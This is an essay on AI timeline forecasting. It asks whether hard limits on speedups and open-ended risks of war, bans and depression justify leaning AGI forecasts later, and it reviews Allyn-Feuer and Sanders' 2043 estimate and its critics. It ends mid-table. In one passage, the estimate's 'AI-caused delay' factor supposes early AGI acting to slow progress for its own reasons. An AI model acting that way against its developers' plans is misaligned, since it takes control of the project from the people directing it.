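# Whether bounded speedups and unbounded delays justify leaning AI timeline forecasts later

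## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that can do almost everything people do with their minds. Forecasters use the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, growth in computing power and company revenue, surveys of researchers, and their own judgement. Most of these methods extend a trend. The trend doesn't account for events such as a war over Taiwan, a treaty against large training runs, a stock market crash or a government crash programme, so forecasters have to decide whether and how to adjust for them.

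One argument for moving AGI forecasts later on balance is that chip factories and power plants take years to build, so AGI can come only so early, while nothing stops it from coming very late. This argument has several steps, and some are much easier to defend than others.

### Why a forecast is a distribution

Nobody knows when, or whether, AGI will arrive, so a careful forecaster spreads probability over many possible dates and leaves some for "never". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is known for expecting AGI soon, but a single date would hide much of the uncertainty in his forecast. The philosopher Toby Ord describes that forecast in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). The milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then.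 He reaches 50% in 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord converts this into American presidential terms, giving 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later, so a government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

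Ord's forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 years to 100 years away. His milestone differs from Kokotajlo's. It is AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The eight years between the two medians therefore reflect this difference as well as any disagreement about timing. Both intervals extend much further after the median than before it. Kokotajlo's early limit is three years before his median and his late limit is more than twenty years after it. Ord's limits are roughly nine years before his median and 88 years after it.

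Statisticians call this shape right skew, meaning that the tail of late dates is longer than the tail of early ones. The median is the date with half the probability on each side, and the mean is the average of all the dates, weighted by probability. If the arrival dates 2028, 2029, 2030, 2035 and 2060 are equally likely, the median is 2030 and the mean is about 2036. Changing the last date to 2160 leaves the median at 2030 but raises the mean to about 2056. If the forecast gives any probability to "never", the mean has no finite value. Whether a rare and very long delay changes the forecast therefore depends a good deal on whether one uses the median or the mean.

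A forecast's mode, or most likely year, can be mistaken for its median. Kokotajlo and colleagues titled their April 2025 scenario *AI 2027* after a year they thought among the most likely, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complains that newspapers later compared the old mode with newer medians, which makes the forecasters' change of mind look bigger than it was.

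The late tail is also the least firm part of these forecasts. Explaining his numbers in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo gave 9% for things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and 6% for no AGI even in 2050, with a "say" before each figure. The 6% does not fit a distribution that leaves at least a 10% chance of no expert-level AI by 2050, unless he was using "AGI" there for something easier. I would not make much of the mismatch, except that long bans and ruinous wars would affect exactly this part of the forecast.

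According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for automated coding, an easier milestone, has since moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

A forecast can have a long late tail even when it excludes wars and bans. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would have a system able to do any coding task its best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. They assumed no pandemic, nuclear war or solar flare, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no serious disruption of supply chains. One of their two models, with Lifland's inputs, still gave a median of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2025 to after 2050.

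Ordinary technical uncertainty is enough to skew a forecast toward later dates. The time remaining is the work remaining divided by the pace of work, so a slower pace than expected adds more years than a pace faster by the same amount removes. The AI Futures Project also told a reader that growth in computing power and human labour will slow in later years, which spreads late dates over more years. The argument about shocks has to justify a lean beyond this existing skew.

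### The argument in premises

Call the distribution before anyone adds outside events the baseline forecast. A shock is an event outside the technical trend that changes the arrival date. A shock that makes AGI arrive later, or never, is a derailment, and one that makes it arrive earlier is a boost. ("Upside" and "downside" here mean earlier and later arrival, with no judgement about which is better.) The argument for leaning later then runs:

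1. Chip production, power supply and experiments take time that money and political will cannot wholly remove. There is therefore a floor date, the earliest date at which AGI could arrive whatever anyone did.
2. Nothing sets a latest date. A ban can stay in force for decades, a war can destroy the factories, and AGI may never arrive.
3. So shocks can delay AGI by more than they can advance it.
4. So a forecaster who allows for shocks should lean later than the baseline.

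The first premise rests on lead times, the delays between ordering a factory, a machine or a power supply and being able to use it. A president who approves a crash programme can still wait years for the chips. It is hard to dispute that lead times limit boosts. How much they limit them is more debatable, because the floor date has little effect unless it is close to the baseline.

Suppose, for illustration, that the floor date is 2029. A boost could then save at most one year if AGI would otherwise have come in 2030, but up to nine if it would have come in 2038. So the argument is strongest for people who already expect AGI soon, and for someone with Ord's median it leaves considerable room for AGI to come earlier. Even a single forecaster's distribution covers both worlds where AGI is nearly here and worlds where it is decades off, and in the slower worlds a boost may save many years.

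The second premise is also weaker than it looks, but for a different reason. Because nothing sets a latest date, very long delays are possible. But we can't infer from this how long a typical ban or war would delay AGI, or whether the work would go faster afterwards because chips and ideas had accumulated in the meantime.

### Range, expected effect and the one-sided list

People who make this argument tend to run three claims together:

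- The possible range of shocks is lopsided: the longest delay exceeds the largest speedup.
- Their expected effect is lopsided: once we weight each shock by its probability, they push arrival later on balance.
- A forecaster may therefore list the derailments and leave out the boosts.

The premises about the floor date and the missing latest date support the claim about range, but they do not establish the claim about expected effect because they contain no probabilities. A lottery ticket can win its buyer millions and lose them only a few pounds, yet buyers lose money on average. Similarly, suppose there is a 40% chance of a crash programme that brings AGI forward by two years and, separately, a 1% chance of a ban that delays it by fifty. In expectation, the programme brings AGI forward by 0.8 years and the ban delays it by 0.5, so the net effect is slightly earlier AGI, even though the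 ban's possible delay is twenty-five times the programme's possible speedup. I made these probabilities up, and with a 5% chance of the ban the answer reverses. Getting from range to expected effect requires estimates of how often each kind of shock happens and how long it lasts.

Leaving boosts off the list requires a still stronger assumption, because it sets their effect at exactly zero. Even if derailments outweigh boosts, subtracting nothing for the boosts will make the forecast too late. The omission does little harm if the boosts are so rare or small that their effect is negligible, or if the baseline already includes them, as it does when the trend being extended includes years of rapidly growing investment. A floor date does not show whether either condition holds, so that has to be checked case by case.

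The forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic is a real example of a one-sided list, because the events they assume away are all derailments and none are boosts, such as a state crash programme or a sudden large increase in funding. This was not a mistake, since they were stating the conditions under which their forecast applied and did not claim that shocks tend in one direction. But a reader who adds the listed events back in to get an unconditional forecast can only move it later, however likely or large boosts are, because every event on the list delays AGI.

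Lifland's and Jurkovic's final medians were later than their models' medians. The final medians come from all-things-considered forecasts, which state what a forecaster believes after adjusting a model's output for what the model leaves out. Lifland's median was 2030, while his two models gave 2027 and 2028. Jurkovic's was 2028, while both of his models gave 2027. The pair mentioned geopolitics and macroeconomics among the influences they considered, but when Lifland later explained his adjustment to the AI Futures Project's readers, he cited the chance that the model rested on confused thinking, that its framework was poor or that it had missed some factor. Such doubts would be a good reason to lean later even if wars and bans were impossible, so a late-leaning forecast is poor evidence that its author accepts the argument about shocks.

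### How the milestone changes the limits

"AGI" covers several milestones, and different limits apply to each. The AI Futures Project's earliest milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. Reaching it requires chips, electricity, money and researchers, and the AI Futures Project thinks growth in these inputs may well slow in the near future. This milestone doesn't require robots, new factories run by AI, or a hospital regulator's permission. If it is only a year or two away, most of the chips that matter are already on order, so a boost couldn't speed things up much, and there is little time for a ban to be imposed.

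Once AI writes all the code, the main limit becomes experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas, and more coding ability helps less and less. AI then has to automate choosing which experiments to run and, after that, the rest of expert work. In some of the group's simulations, software improvements alone take AI far beyond human ability within months. In others, progress stalls until more chips are available, so the lead times of chip factories matter much more. Automating hardware design and production could ease the compute shortage, though it has longer lead times than software work.

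Lifland's adjustments show how much the choice of milestone matters. In January 2026, working from one model, he put his median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model's output and his median for expert-level AI about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project says he chose the earlier date because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Neither omission is a shock in the sense used here. Still, he adjusted in opposite directions for two milestones that many people would call AGI, so a general rule that omitted factors push AGI later cannot be right.

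Economy-wide automation faces limits that have little to do with chips. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He separately forecasts the gap between AGI and AI actually doing half of those jobs. He gives even odds that the gap will be less than ten years, and attributes almost all of the probability of a longer one to regulation. A licensing law, for example, could delay the use of AI by a decade without delaying the capability. Someone forecasting use should therefore expect more delay from politics than someone forecasting capability, and the two will misunderstand each other if both say "AGI".

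Wording alone can shift a forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for every occupation becoming fully automatable. That 69-year difference is longer than most of the delays people propose adding to forecasts for a war or a ban. The AI Futures Project cites the two dates as a reason to distrust expert opinion on AI timelines.

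### Three positions

Some forecasters accept the argument and lean later, because they think derailments are likely enough and long enough to outweigh anything that could speed up AGI's arrival. Others think a forecaster should estimate boosts as carefully as derailments and let the estimates determine which way to lean. A third option is to leave such shocks out and publish a forecast conditional on certain events not happening. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project adopted a version of this approach, and its forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

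## The case for leaning forecasts toward delay

An AI project needs chips, electricity, money, researchers, data and legal permission, and it has to wait if any one of these is missing. Suppose the algorithms for AGI will be ready in 2029, the power supply in 2030 and the chips in 2031, so that AGI arrives in 2031. A war that delays the chips by three years delays AGI by three years. But a crash programme that delivers the chips three years early brings AGI forward by only one year, because the power supply won't be ready until 2030. To gain the full three years, the programme would also have to bring the power supply forward by two years and the algorithms by one.

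This argument is better than the one from a floor date because it applies to the expected effect of shocks as well as their range. Suppose a project needs two inputs, each independently and equally likely to be ready in 2029 or 2031. Each is ready in 2030 on average, but the project has to wait for the later one. There is a 75% chance that at least one isn't ready until 2031, so the project's average arrival date is 2030.5. With five such inputs, it is almost 2031. Shocks therefore delay the project on average even when good and bad luck are equally likely and equally large.

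A shortage of one input causes less delay if other inputs can partly replace it. For example, a project with better algorithms needs fewer chips, so a chip shortage slows it without stopping it. A boost can also reach several inputs at once, as when a government pays for chips and power stations in the same budget. And a baseline that extends a past trend already includes some delay, because past shortages slowed that trend. A forecaster who leans later because inputs might be missing should therefore count only delays that would be worse than usual.

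Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, put detailed numbers on the case for delay. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, though he wrote in a personal capacity. They argue in part that money can't remove the wait for hardware. In the early-2020s car-chip shortage, carmakers had hundreds of billions of dollars of revenue at stake and didn't even need the most advanced chips, yet the chip industry could not meet their demand within three years. A power station takes about two years to build if it runs on renewable energy, four if it burns fuel, and a decade, including planning and approval, if it is nuclear. These waits also slow recovery from a war, because a country that loses its chip factories has to wait for new ones.

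Bans often have no end date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give examples of technologies that societies have held back, including nuclear power since the 1970s and human cloning since the 1990s. But an open-ended restriction can turn out to be short. Another of their examples, genetic tests sold directly to American consumers, was held back only from 2013 to 2017.

### The 2043 estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their essay for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to about 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people could quickly and cheaply train to do almost every task of economic or strategic value, at roughly the cost of a human worker or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this transformative AGI. They set the cost limit at $25 an hour, including robot bodies and a share of the training costs,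 and required the systems to be in use at scale by 2043.

This milestone is much harder to reach than those in most current forecasts. An AI as intelligent as a person, writing best-selling books and well-cited scientific papers, would not meet it if it cost too much to run. An inexpensive AI would also fall short if it could do only half of valuable human work.

The authors then named ten conditions that all have to hold, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

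| Condition, by 2043 | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI exist | 60% | Judgement: nobody knows how, but progress is promising |
| AI can learn tasks faster than people do | 40% | Judgement: many skills need slow, step-by-step feedback |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | A range of computing needs, set against expected hardware gains |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | Judgement: basic tasks remain unsolved, but the trend is good |
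| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | Average over seven possible sizes of build-out |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Guess |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | Guess |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 40% chance of severe war, 75% chance that it delays AGI past 2042 |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 5% risk from natural pandemics, 5% from engineered ones |
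| Depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 10% chance of depression, half of them long enough to matter |

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" estimates about a 1.1% chance that all five required technical steps succeed and about a 38% chance that none of five possible derailments occurs, which multiply to 0.4%. The paper admits that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to produce a small number.

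Without derailments, the estimate would still be only 1.1%, so they are not the main reason it is low. The most demanding step is getting the running cost of AGI down to $25 an hour. "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" estimates that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than human brains, and that hardware would improve at most about a hundredfold within fifteen years. AGI would therefore probably have to use far less computation than a brain does. But derailments would matter a great deal to someone more optimistic about the technology, because they would cut a 50% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 to 19%.

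### Where the derailment figures come from

Regulation and war are the two largest risks, at 30% each. The authors give reasons for the regulation figure but don't calculate it. They expect regulation to become more likely as AI approaches human ability, because people will fear for their jobs and governments will worry about national security. They assign a separate 10% to delay caused by AI itself, in which early AGI, still too expensive to transform the economy, warns people that going further is dangerous or acts to slow progress for its own reasons.

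Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started their estimate of the risk of war from other people's forecasts. Six superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had given a 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years, which comes to 36% over fifteen years if the yearly risk stays constant. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 40% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2035, and between 20% and 45% for various kinds of world war by mid-century. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders preferred lower figures, perhaps 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war. The chance of at least one is then 37% if the two risks are independent, and less if they overlap.

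They then raised the combined chance of a severe war to 40%, because a country on the verge of AGI would threaten its rivals' exports and military power, and the rivals might attack while they still could. Most of the 40% comes from a possible war over Taiwan, where the company TSMC made all of the most advanced AI chips. They estimated that three in four severe wars would push transformative AGI past 2042, which gives a 30% risk of derailment (40% times 75%). How long such a war would delay AI is a separate, difficult question, but the 75% estimate doesn't require a very long delay.

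The depression figure rests on a single event, which is very little to go on. American patent applications fell by more than 40% in the Great Depression and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. Counting this as one technology-slowing depression in about 200 years gives a 10% chance of another within twenty years. The authors assumed that half of such depressions would delay transformative AGI past the deadline, which leaves a 5% risk. They acknowledge that plenty of inventions appeared in the 1930s. Even doubling this risk would hardly change the overall estimate.

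Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had more data for pandemics. One study put the yearly risk of a pandemic as bad as the 1918 influenza at about 1%, or 18% over twenty years. But they gave natural pandemics only a 5% chance of derailing AGI, because vaccines might arrive quickly, the delay might be short, or AGI might come first.

### Missing a deadline and waiting for decades

All five factors concern whether AGI misses a deadline. According to the paper, if transformative AGI came by 2043 at all, it would most likely come in the last five years, so a delay of a few years would often be enough to push it past the date. A war that delays AGI by six years therefore counts the same as one that delays it by sixty. The 0.4% estimate would be nearly the same if no shock could delay AGI by more than ten years. The estimate supports the claim that derailments are likely, but it doesn't depend on delays having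 no upper limit.

That premise matters more in the paper's estimate for 2100. The paper assumes that, with nearly eighty years available, a war or a depression could stop the work for decades and still leave time to finish. The chance of avoiding derailment therefore rises to about 72%. That leaves a 28% chance that some shock prevents transformative AGI for the rest of the century when the technology would otherwise have been ready. The individual risks are 10% each for regulation and war, 5% each for AI-caused delay and pandemics, and 2% for depression. The technical steps multiply to about 57%, which brings the overall estimate to 41%.

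If these figures are anywhere near right, very long delays are likely enough to affect a forecast substantially. But the authors offer the 2100 figures only as a reasonable guess. They collected war forecasts for 2043 but have no equivalent for 2100, and the 2100 figures depend on whether the world would stay unable or unwilling to build AGI for several generations, which is harder to estimate than the outbreak of a war.

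Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also tell readers who expect transformative AGI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment odds substantially, because a shock can delay AGI only if it happens first. On the superforecasters' numbers, the risk of a Taiwan conflict is 14% over five years, compared with 36% over fifteen. This is a problem for the argument from a floor date, which is strongest for forecasters who expect AGI soon.

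### Are the boosts already in the estimate?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include five derailment factors but no matching list of factors that could speed progress. They say their probabilities for the technical steps already account for faster construction, because each one assumes a world on its way to transformative AGI. In such a world, they expect companies to build chip factories and power stations much faster than they did in 2023.

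For example, to estimate the chance that production of chips and power will grow enough, the authors considered seven sizes of build-out, from fewer than 100,000 wafers (the discs of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips) to more than a billion, and treated all seven as equally likely to be necessary. They gave the two smallest a 98% chance of success and the two largest less than 1%, and the average of all seven is 46%. A billion wafers would require production to grow by 85% a year for fifteen years. The authors argue that by giving even that growth a small chance, they have allowed for the possibility that AI transforms manufacturing.

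This answer is fair for commercial demand, since a separate boost for "companies build factories faster because AI is profitable" would count the same thing twice. It is less convincing for a state crash programme. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mostly consider private investors, who they doubt would risk $100 billion or $1 trillion on a venture that might fail. A government that feared losing a race might spend the money anyway. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect news of an American lead to make Russia or China more likely to attack, but the same news could lead either country to start its own crash programme, which none of the ten factors covers. Including that possibility would raise the 0.4%, though the technical steps would still keep the total low.

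They also considered whether AI could remove the physical limits itself, but thought this unlikely by 2043. They expected the first AGIs to be expensive and to arrive late in the period, leaving little time to build new factories. They also thought research lacked money more than intelligence, since only a tiny fraction of the world's many clever people worked on AI or chips. Computers had already helped engineers design better computers for decades without causing a sudden jump.

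### Adding time for unknown problems

Another reason to lean later is that unforeseen problems usually cause delays. A plan includes the steps that people know about, so a surprise is more likely to add a step than to remove one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when cars would drive themselves. They classed 27 as too optimistic and the other four as still undecided. Many came from the heads of car and technology companies, who had reasons to promise early dates, so disinterested forecasters would probably have done better.

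Surprises in AI development have sometimes moved forecasts earlier. The researcher Tom Davidson built a model of how AI would automate its own development, which gave 2040 for AGI under his original settings. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, the model's median with the newer data is in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Eli Lifland of the same group has explained how he adjusts for unknown problems. In December 2025 the group's model, with his inputs, gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved his own median about a year and a half later, to mid-2032. He moved his 90th percentile, the date by which he gives a 90% chance of arrival, by 23 years, from 2062 to 2085. One would expect this much larger shift in the late tail from a forecaster who believed that delays have no upper limit.

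But Lifland leaned later mainly for two reasons unrelated to bans or wars. First, the model might have unnoticed mistakes or limitations. He had forecast later dates than his earlier models for the same reason, and by the end of 2025 he thought his 2030 median for a similar coding milestone looked closer to the truth than those models' dates. Second, the model assumes that progress in training data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, and he guessed that data would slow AI development a little more than that, at least where AI-generated data is a poor substitute. He made a smaller adjustment than last time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

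Lifland's adjustment is very weak evidence that shocks justify leaning forecasts later. The AI Futures Project's supplementary materials implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but in August 2026 the group said that its forecasters had not thought much about whether to include them. Some had been assuming that the forecasts excluded such slowdowns, so readers could not have known whether the 2085 figure allowed for a ban.

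Lifland's forecast for progress after the Automated Coder was earlier than the model's. He thought unknown problems were a reason to expect delay here too, but that the automation the model left out mattered more. He raised the chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, within three years of the Automated Coder from 43% to 60%.

His colleagues used the same model but differed on which way to lean. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he didn't immediately know whether his own view should be earlier or later than the model's, and in August 2026 he set his forecast for automated coding one month earlier. Brendan Halstead leaned later, cutting the model's chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The specific reasons he could name pointed in both directions.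 He feared that reliability problems in AI systems might slow coding down, but he also expected more investment in computing than the model projected. He thought "other unknown unknowns" should move the median later.

### The forecasts since December 2025

According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland had moved his median from 2032 to mid-2030 by April 2026, largely because AI systems had improved at long coding tasks faster than the group expected. In August he still leaned later than the model, for the same two reasons.

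In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder. A company that reached it would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. The new forecast followed an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and would not have been surprised by a total speed anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

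If the 2027 forecast is right, the December 2025 model was already too late and Lifland's adjustment increased the error. Adding time for unknown problems seemed to have helped him with the earlier model, but by his later view it misled him with the next one. Two cases from one forecaster can't establish which way unknown factors usually shift timelines, and the 2027 forecast is still untested. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not.

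METR's estimate also counts against part of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' claim that AI would do little to speed up its own development, but only part, because a lab that does research twice as fast still has to wait for chips and power. Their milestone, unlike the 2027 forecast, required robots and a huge build-out of hardware.

Wars, pandemics and depressions would have little time to delay a milestone expected in 2027, but governments or AI companies could respond to the forecast itself. Zvi, who thinks the world needs more time, notes that they may agree to slow or pause frontier development, which would lengthen timelines. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders similarly expected regulation to become more likely as AGI got closer. The possibility of a deliberate slowdown is therefore the best reason to lean a very early forecast later, if there is a substantial chance that the slowdown would happen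 in time and last.

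## The case for counting speedups as fully as delays

A forecaster can accept that chip factories limit what a boost achieves, and that governments might pause AI, and still count speedups as well as delays. If a boost can save at most two years, the forecaster should include it as saving up to two years rather than leave it out. Similarly, an insurance policy that pays out at most £10,000 still costs the insurer money, so the insurer prices it by estimating how often people will claim and for how much.

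Suppose a crash programme would bring AGI forward by three years if nothing got in the way, but AGI can't arrive before 2029. If AGI would otherwise have come in 2030, the programme brings it forward by one year. If it would have come in 2034 or 2040, the programme brings it forward by the full three. For a forecaster who thinks those three dates are equally likely, the average speedup is about 2.3 years, so the 2029 limit removes less than a quarter of it. If the programme has a 30% chance of happening, the expected speedup is 0.7 years. The limit would remove much more for someone who put nearly all their probability on 2030, but even they would expect a speedup of almost a year if the programme happened.

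Someone who counts both speedups and delays may still lean toward later forecasts, if delays are likely enough and long enough on average to outweigh the speedups. But they have to estimate the speedups to reach that conclusion.

### Events that push both ways

Sorting events into boosts and derailments is harder when one event is both. A war over Taiwan would cut off the supply of chips, but it might also lead governments to spend more on AI than any private investor would.

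In the 2043 estimate by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, war can only lower the chance of transformative AGI. A commenter on the essay objected that the harm from a war has its own line in the calculation, while any help would have to be hidden in the technical steps, if it was included at all. When Sanders asked roughly how likely an invasion of Taiwan was to raise the chance of transformative AGI by 2043, the commenter said maybe 20%, with higher odds if the war started by 2030 and odds near zero if it started in 2041. Timing matters because a wartime programme would still need years to build factories.

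Odds like these would change the average delay only a little. Suppose four wars in five delay AGI by five years, and the fifth brings it forward by two. The average effect is a delay of 3.6 years, compared with 4 years if one ignores the speedup, so war is still clearly a derailment.

The speedup can matter much more when the question is whether AGI meets a deadline it will probably miss. The technical steps in the 2043 estimate have a 1.1% chance of success, so transformative AGI misses the deadline in about 99% of cases even in peacetime. A 30% risk of derailment by war lowers the 1.1% by about 0.3 percentage points. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a severe war, and that such a war would get AGI built in time in one in fifty of the cases that would otherwise miss the deadline. That adds about 0.8 points, so war would raise the estimate overall. The one in fifty is only an illustration,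 and it can't be derived from the commenter's 20%, because a war might improve the odds only slightly.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who criticised the estimate, thinks disruptions tend to slow technology down, but also that they tend to raise very small probabilities by adding uncertainty. The second effect disappears for a forecaster who already gives AGI a 90% chance by some date, because AGI would then arrive on time in most scenarios without a war, and a war could speed it up enough to matter only in the few where it would otherwise be late.

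### Must every step succeed?

Christiano also wrote a long critique of the estimate's method. His main complaint was that it multiplies the chances of many separate successes, even though a very good result in one area could make up for a poor one in another. For example, better algorithms can compensate for expensive chips. He compared the method to putting the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above its average at 1 in 32, as if each of the five had to be above its own average. If the quantities follow independent bell curves, the right answer is 1 in 2.

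Sanders replied that the probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps. He said the authors' 46% for chip production would have been much lower without that assumption. Christiano answered that the same objection applies to conditional probabilities.

I think Christiano is right about the principle. Conditional probabilities correct for steps that tend to succeed together, but not for steps that aren't necessary. Suppose AGI becomes affordable once the cost of running it falls a hundredfold, and a forecaster's checklist requires tenfold improvements from both hardware and algorithms. If hardware improves threefold and algorithms fiftyfold, the cost falls 150-fold and AGI is affordable, but the forecaster still counts this as a failure because hardware fell short. Conditional probabilities can't fix this, because the checklist describes a narrower event than AGI becoming affordable.

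It is less clear how badly this affects the 2043 estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered a wide range of computing requirements, some far below their estimate for the human brain, so they did allow for unusually good algorithms reducing the need for hardware. Christiano later added a note saying that this made part of his criticism unfair. He then wondered what the separate 60% for algorithms and 40% for fast learning were supposed to represent.

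The objection applies more directly to shocks, because delays and speedups can cancel. If a war delays AGI by three years and a crash programme speeds it up by two, AGI arrives one year late and may still meet the deadline. The 2043 estimate cannot account for this, because it includes only the probability that each shock derails AGI. Christiano said that difficulties of this kind are factors to add up. He read the 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war as an adjustment that lengthens the timeline, and suggested that the authors also list considerations that shorten it.

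Adding up the years can also make a forecast later. A project with four years to spare could absorb either of two three-year delays, but the two together would make it miss its deadline. A yes-or-no list could therefore understate the risk from several moderate delays, even though it leaves out speedups.

### Taiwan, regulation and a symmetric model

Another critic argued that the paper's estimate was inconsistent with its own conditions. The estimated risk of war is conditional on an enormous expansion of chip production, and Taiwan would probably matter far less in such a world than it did in 2023. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the paper's odds of derailment over Taiwan were perhaps too high, because they were based too closely on the current distribution of factories.

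This objection holds, although more chips wouldn't necessarily make Taiwan unimportant. The new factories might be in Taiwan, or those elsewhere might have no spare capacity. Sanders described a possible 2035 in which Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, already dominates production at both Samsung and TSMC, so it could not move its orders to Samsung if TSMC's factories stopped. Cutting the war risk from 30% to 15% would raise the headline estimate only from 0.4% to about 0.5%. For someone who gives the technical steps a 50% chance, it would raise the overall figure from 19% to about 23%.

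The critic made a similar point about regulation. Heavy regulation would slow both algorithms and hardware, so if both have improved quickly, heavy regulation probably hasn't happened. Sanders answered that the estimate assumes the technical steps would happen if nothing derailed them, not that they have already happened. In 2035 a world could be on course for AGI, and strict new laws could still come in 2036. This answers most of the objection, and on further thought the critic no longer necessarily disagreed with the 70% chance of avoiding derailment by regulation.

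The critic then proposed a more symmetric model, which needs three probabilities:

- the chance that AGI is on track to meet the deadline if nothing extreme happens
- the chance that a shock derails it, given that it is on track
- the chance that a shock puts it back on track, given that it isn't

The third probability covered three possible boosts: an international race like the race to the Moon, an expensive early AGI that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and very fast economic growth that greatly increases spending on AI. The critic gave each a 5% chance of rescuing a project that would otherwise miss the deadline, so the chance that at least one does is 14%. With the paper's figures for everything else, the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 becomes about 14%, more than thirty times the paper's estimate. If each boost had only a 1% chance, the result would still be about 3%.

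Sanders accepted that the authors had not explicitly given these scenarios any probability. He also agreed that doing so is very reasonable and leads to much higher numbers. This suggests that the technical steps leave out at least the possibility of an international race.

The 5% figures are probably too high if one accepts the rest of the estimate. The critic conceded that projects that miss the deadline would often miss it by decades, while those that meet it would do so narrowly, which makes derailing a project easier than rescuing one. By the estimate's own numbers, a race that guaranteed enough chips and power but changed nothing else would raise the chance of completing the technical steps only from 1.1% to 2.3%. Most of the remaining difficulty is in algorithms, learning and running costs. To have a large effect, a race would also have to improve those, perhaps by using AI to speed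 up the research.

So the symmetric model shows that leaving out boosts can change a very low estimate severalfold, even if each boost is unlikely to work, but it doesn't establish that the answer is 14%. The critic added that the difference between 3%, 30% and 60% would depend mainly on the technical steps, and I agree that most of the disagreement about 2043 is about those steps.

### Adjusting a forecast in both directions

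A forecaster can include a speedup along with its limits, as Eli Lifland did in December 2025. He raised the AI Futures Project model's chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder from 43% to 60%, but raised the chance of it within one year only from 26% to 30%.

His main reason was that the model leaves out the automation of hardware and of the wider economy. He thought this automation might make a substantial difference within a year, despite its longer lead times. He also expected projects with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs less experiment compute. The sizes of his adjustments fit this reasoning, because a year leaves little time to build anything.

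He still expected unknown problems to slow progress, so he had to weigh the reasons for speedup against the reasons for delay. A forecaster who listed only reasons for delay could not have done this.

The effect on his dates was large. His January 2026 medians, a year and a half later than the model's for the Automated Coder and a year and a half earlier for expert-level AI, were only two and a half years apart, compared with about five and a half for the model's. If he had carried the first delay through and made no allowance for the missing automation, he would have put expert-level AI around the start of 2038 instead of the start of 2035. (The gap between two medians isn't exactly the median gap, but it is close enough to show the size of the adjustment.)

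The same reasoning applies to shocks, although the omitted automation isn't one. A boost with a long lead time should have little effect on the next year and more on later years.

Brendan Halstead used a more mechanical method in the AI Futures Project's update of 16 August 2026, which he wrote with Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo. He adjusted the model's simulations of the time between the Automated Coder and expert-level AI. For each simulation, he drew a maximum length from four equally likely options: two years, five years, ten years or no maximum. If the simulated gap was longer than the maximum, he shortened it to the maximum. The table shows how this changes gaps of different lengths.

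| Simulated gap | Two-year maximum | Five-year maximum | Ten-year maximum | No maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 years | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
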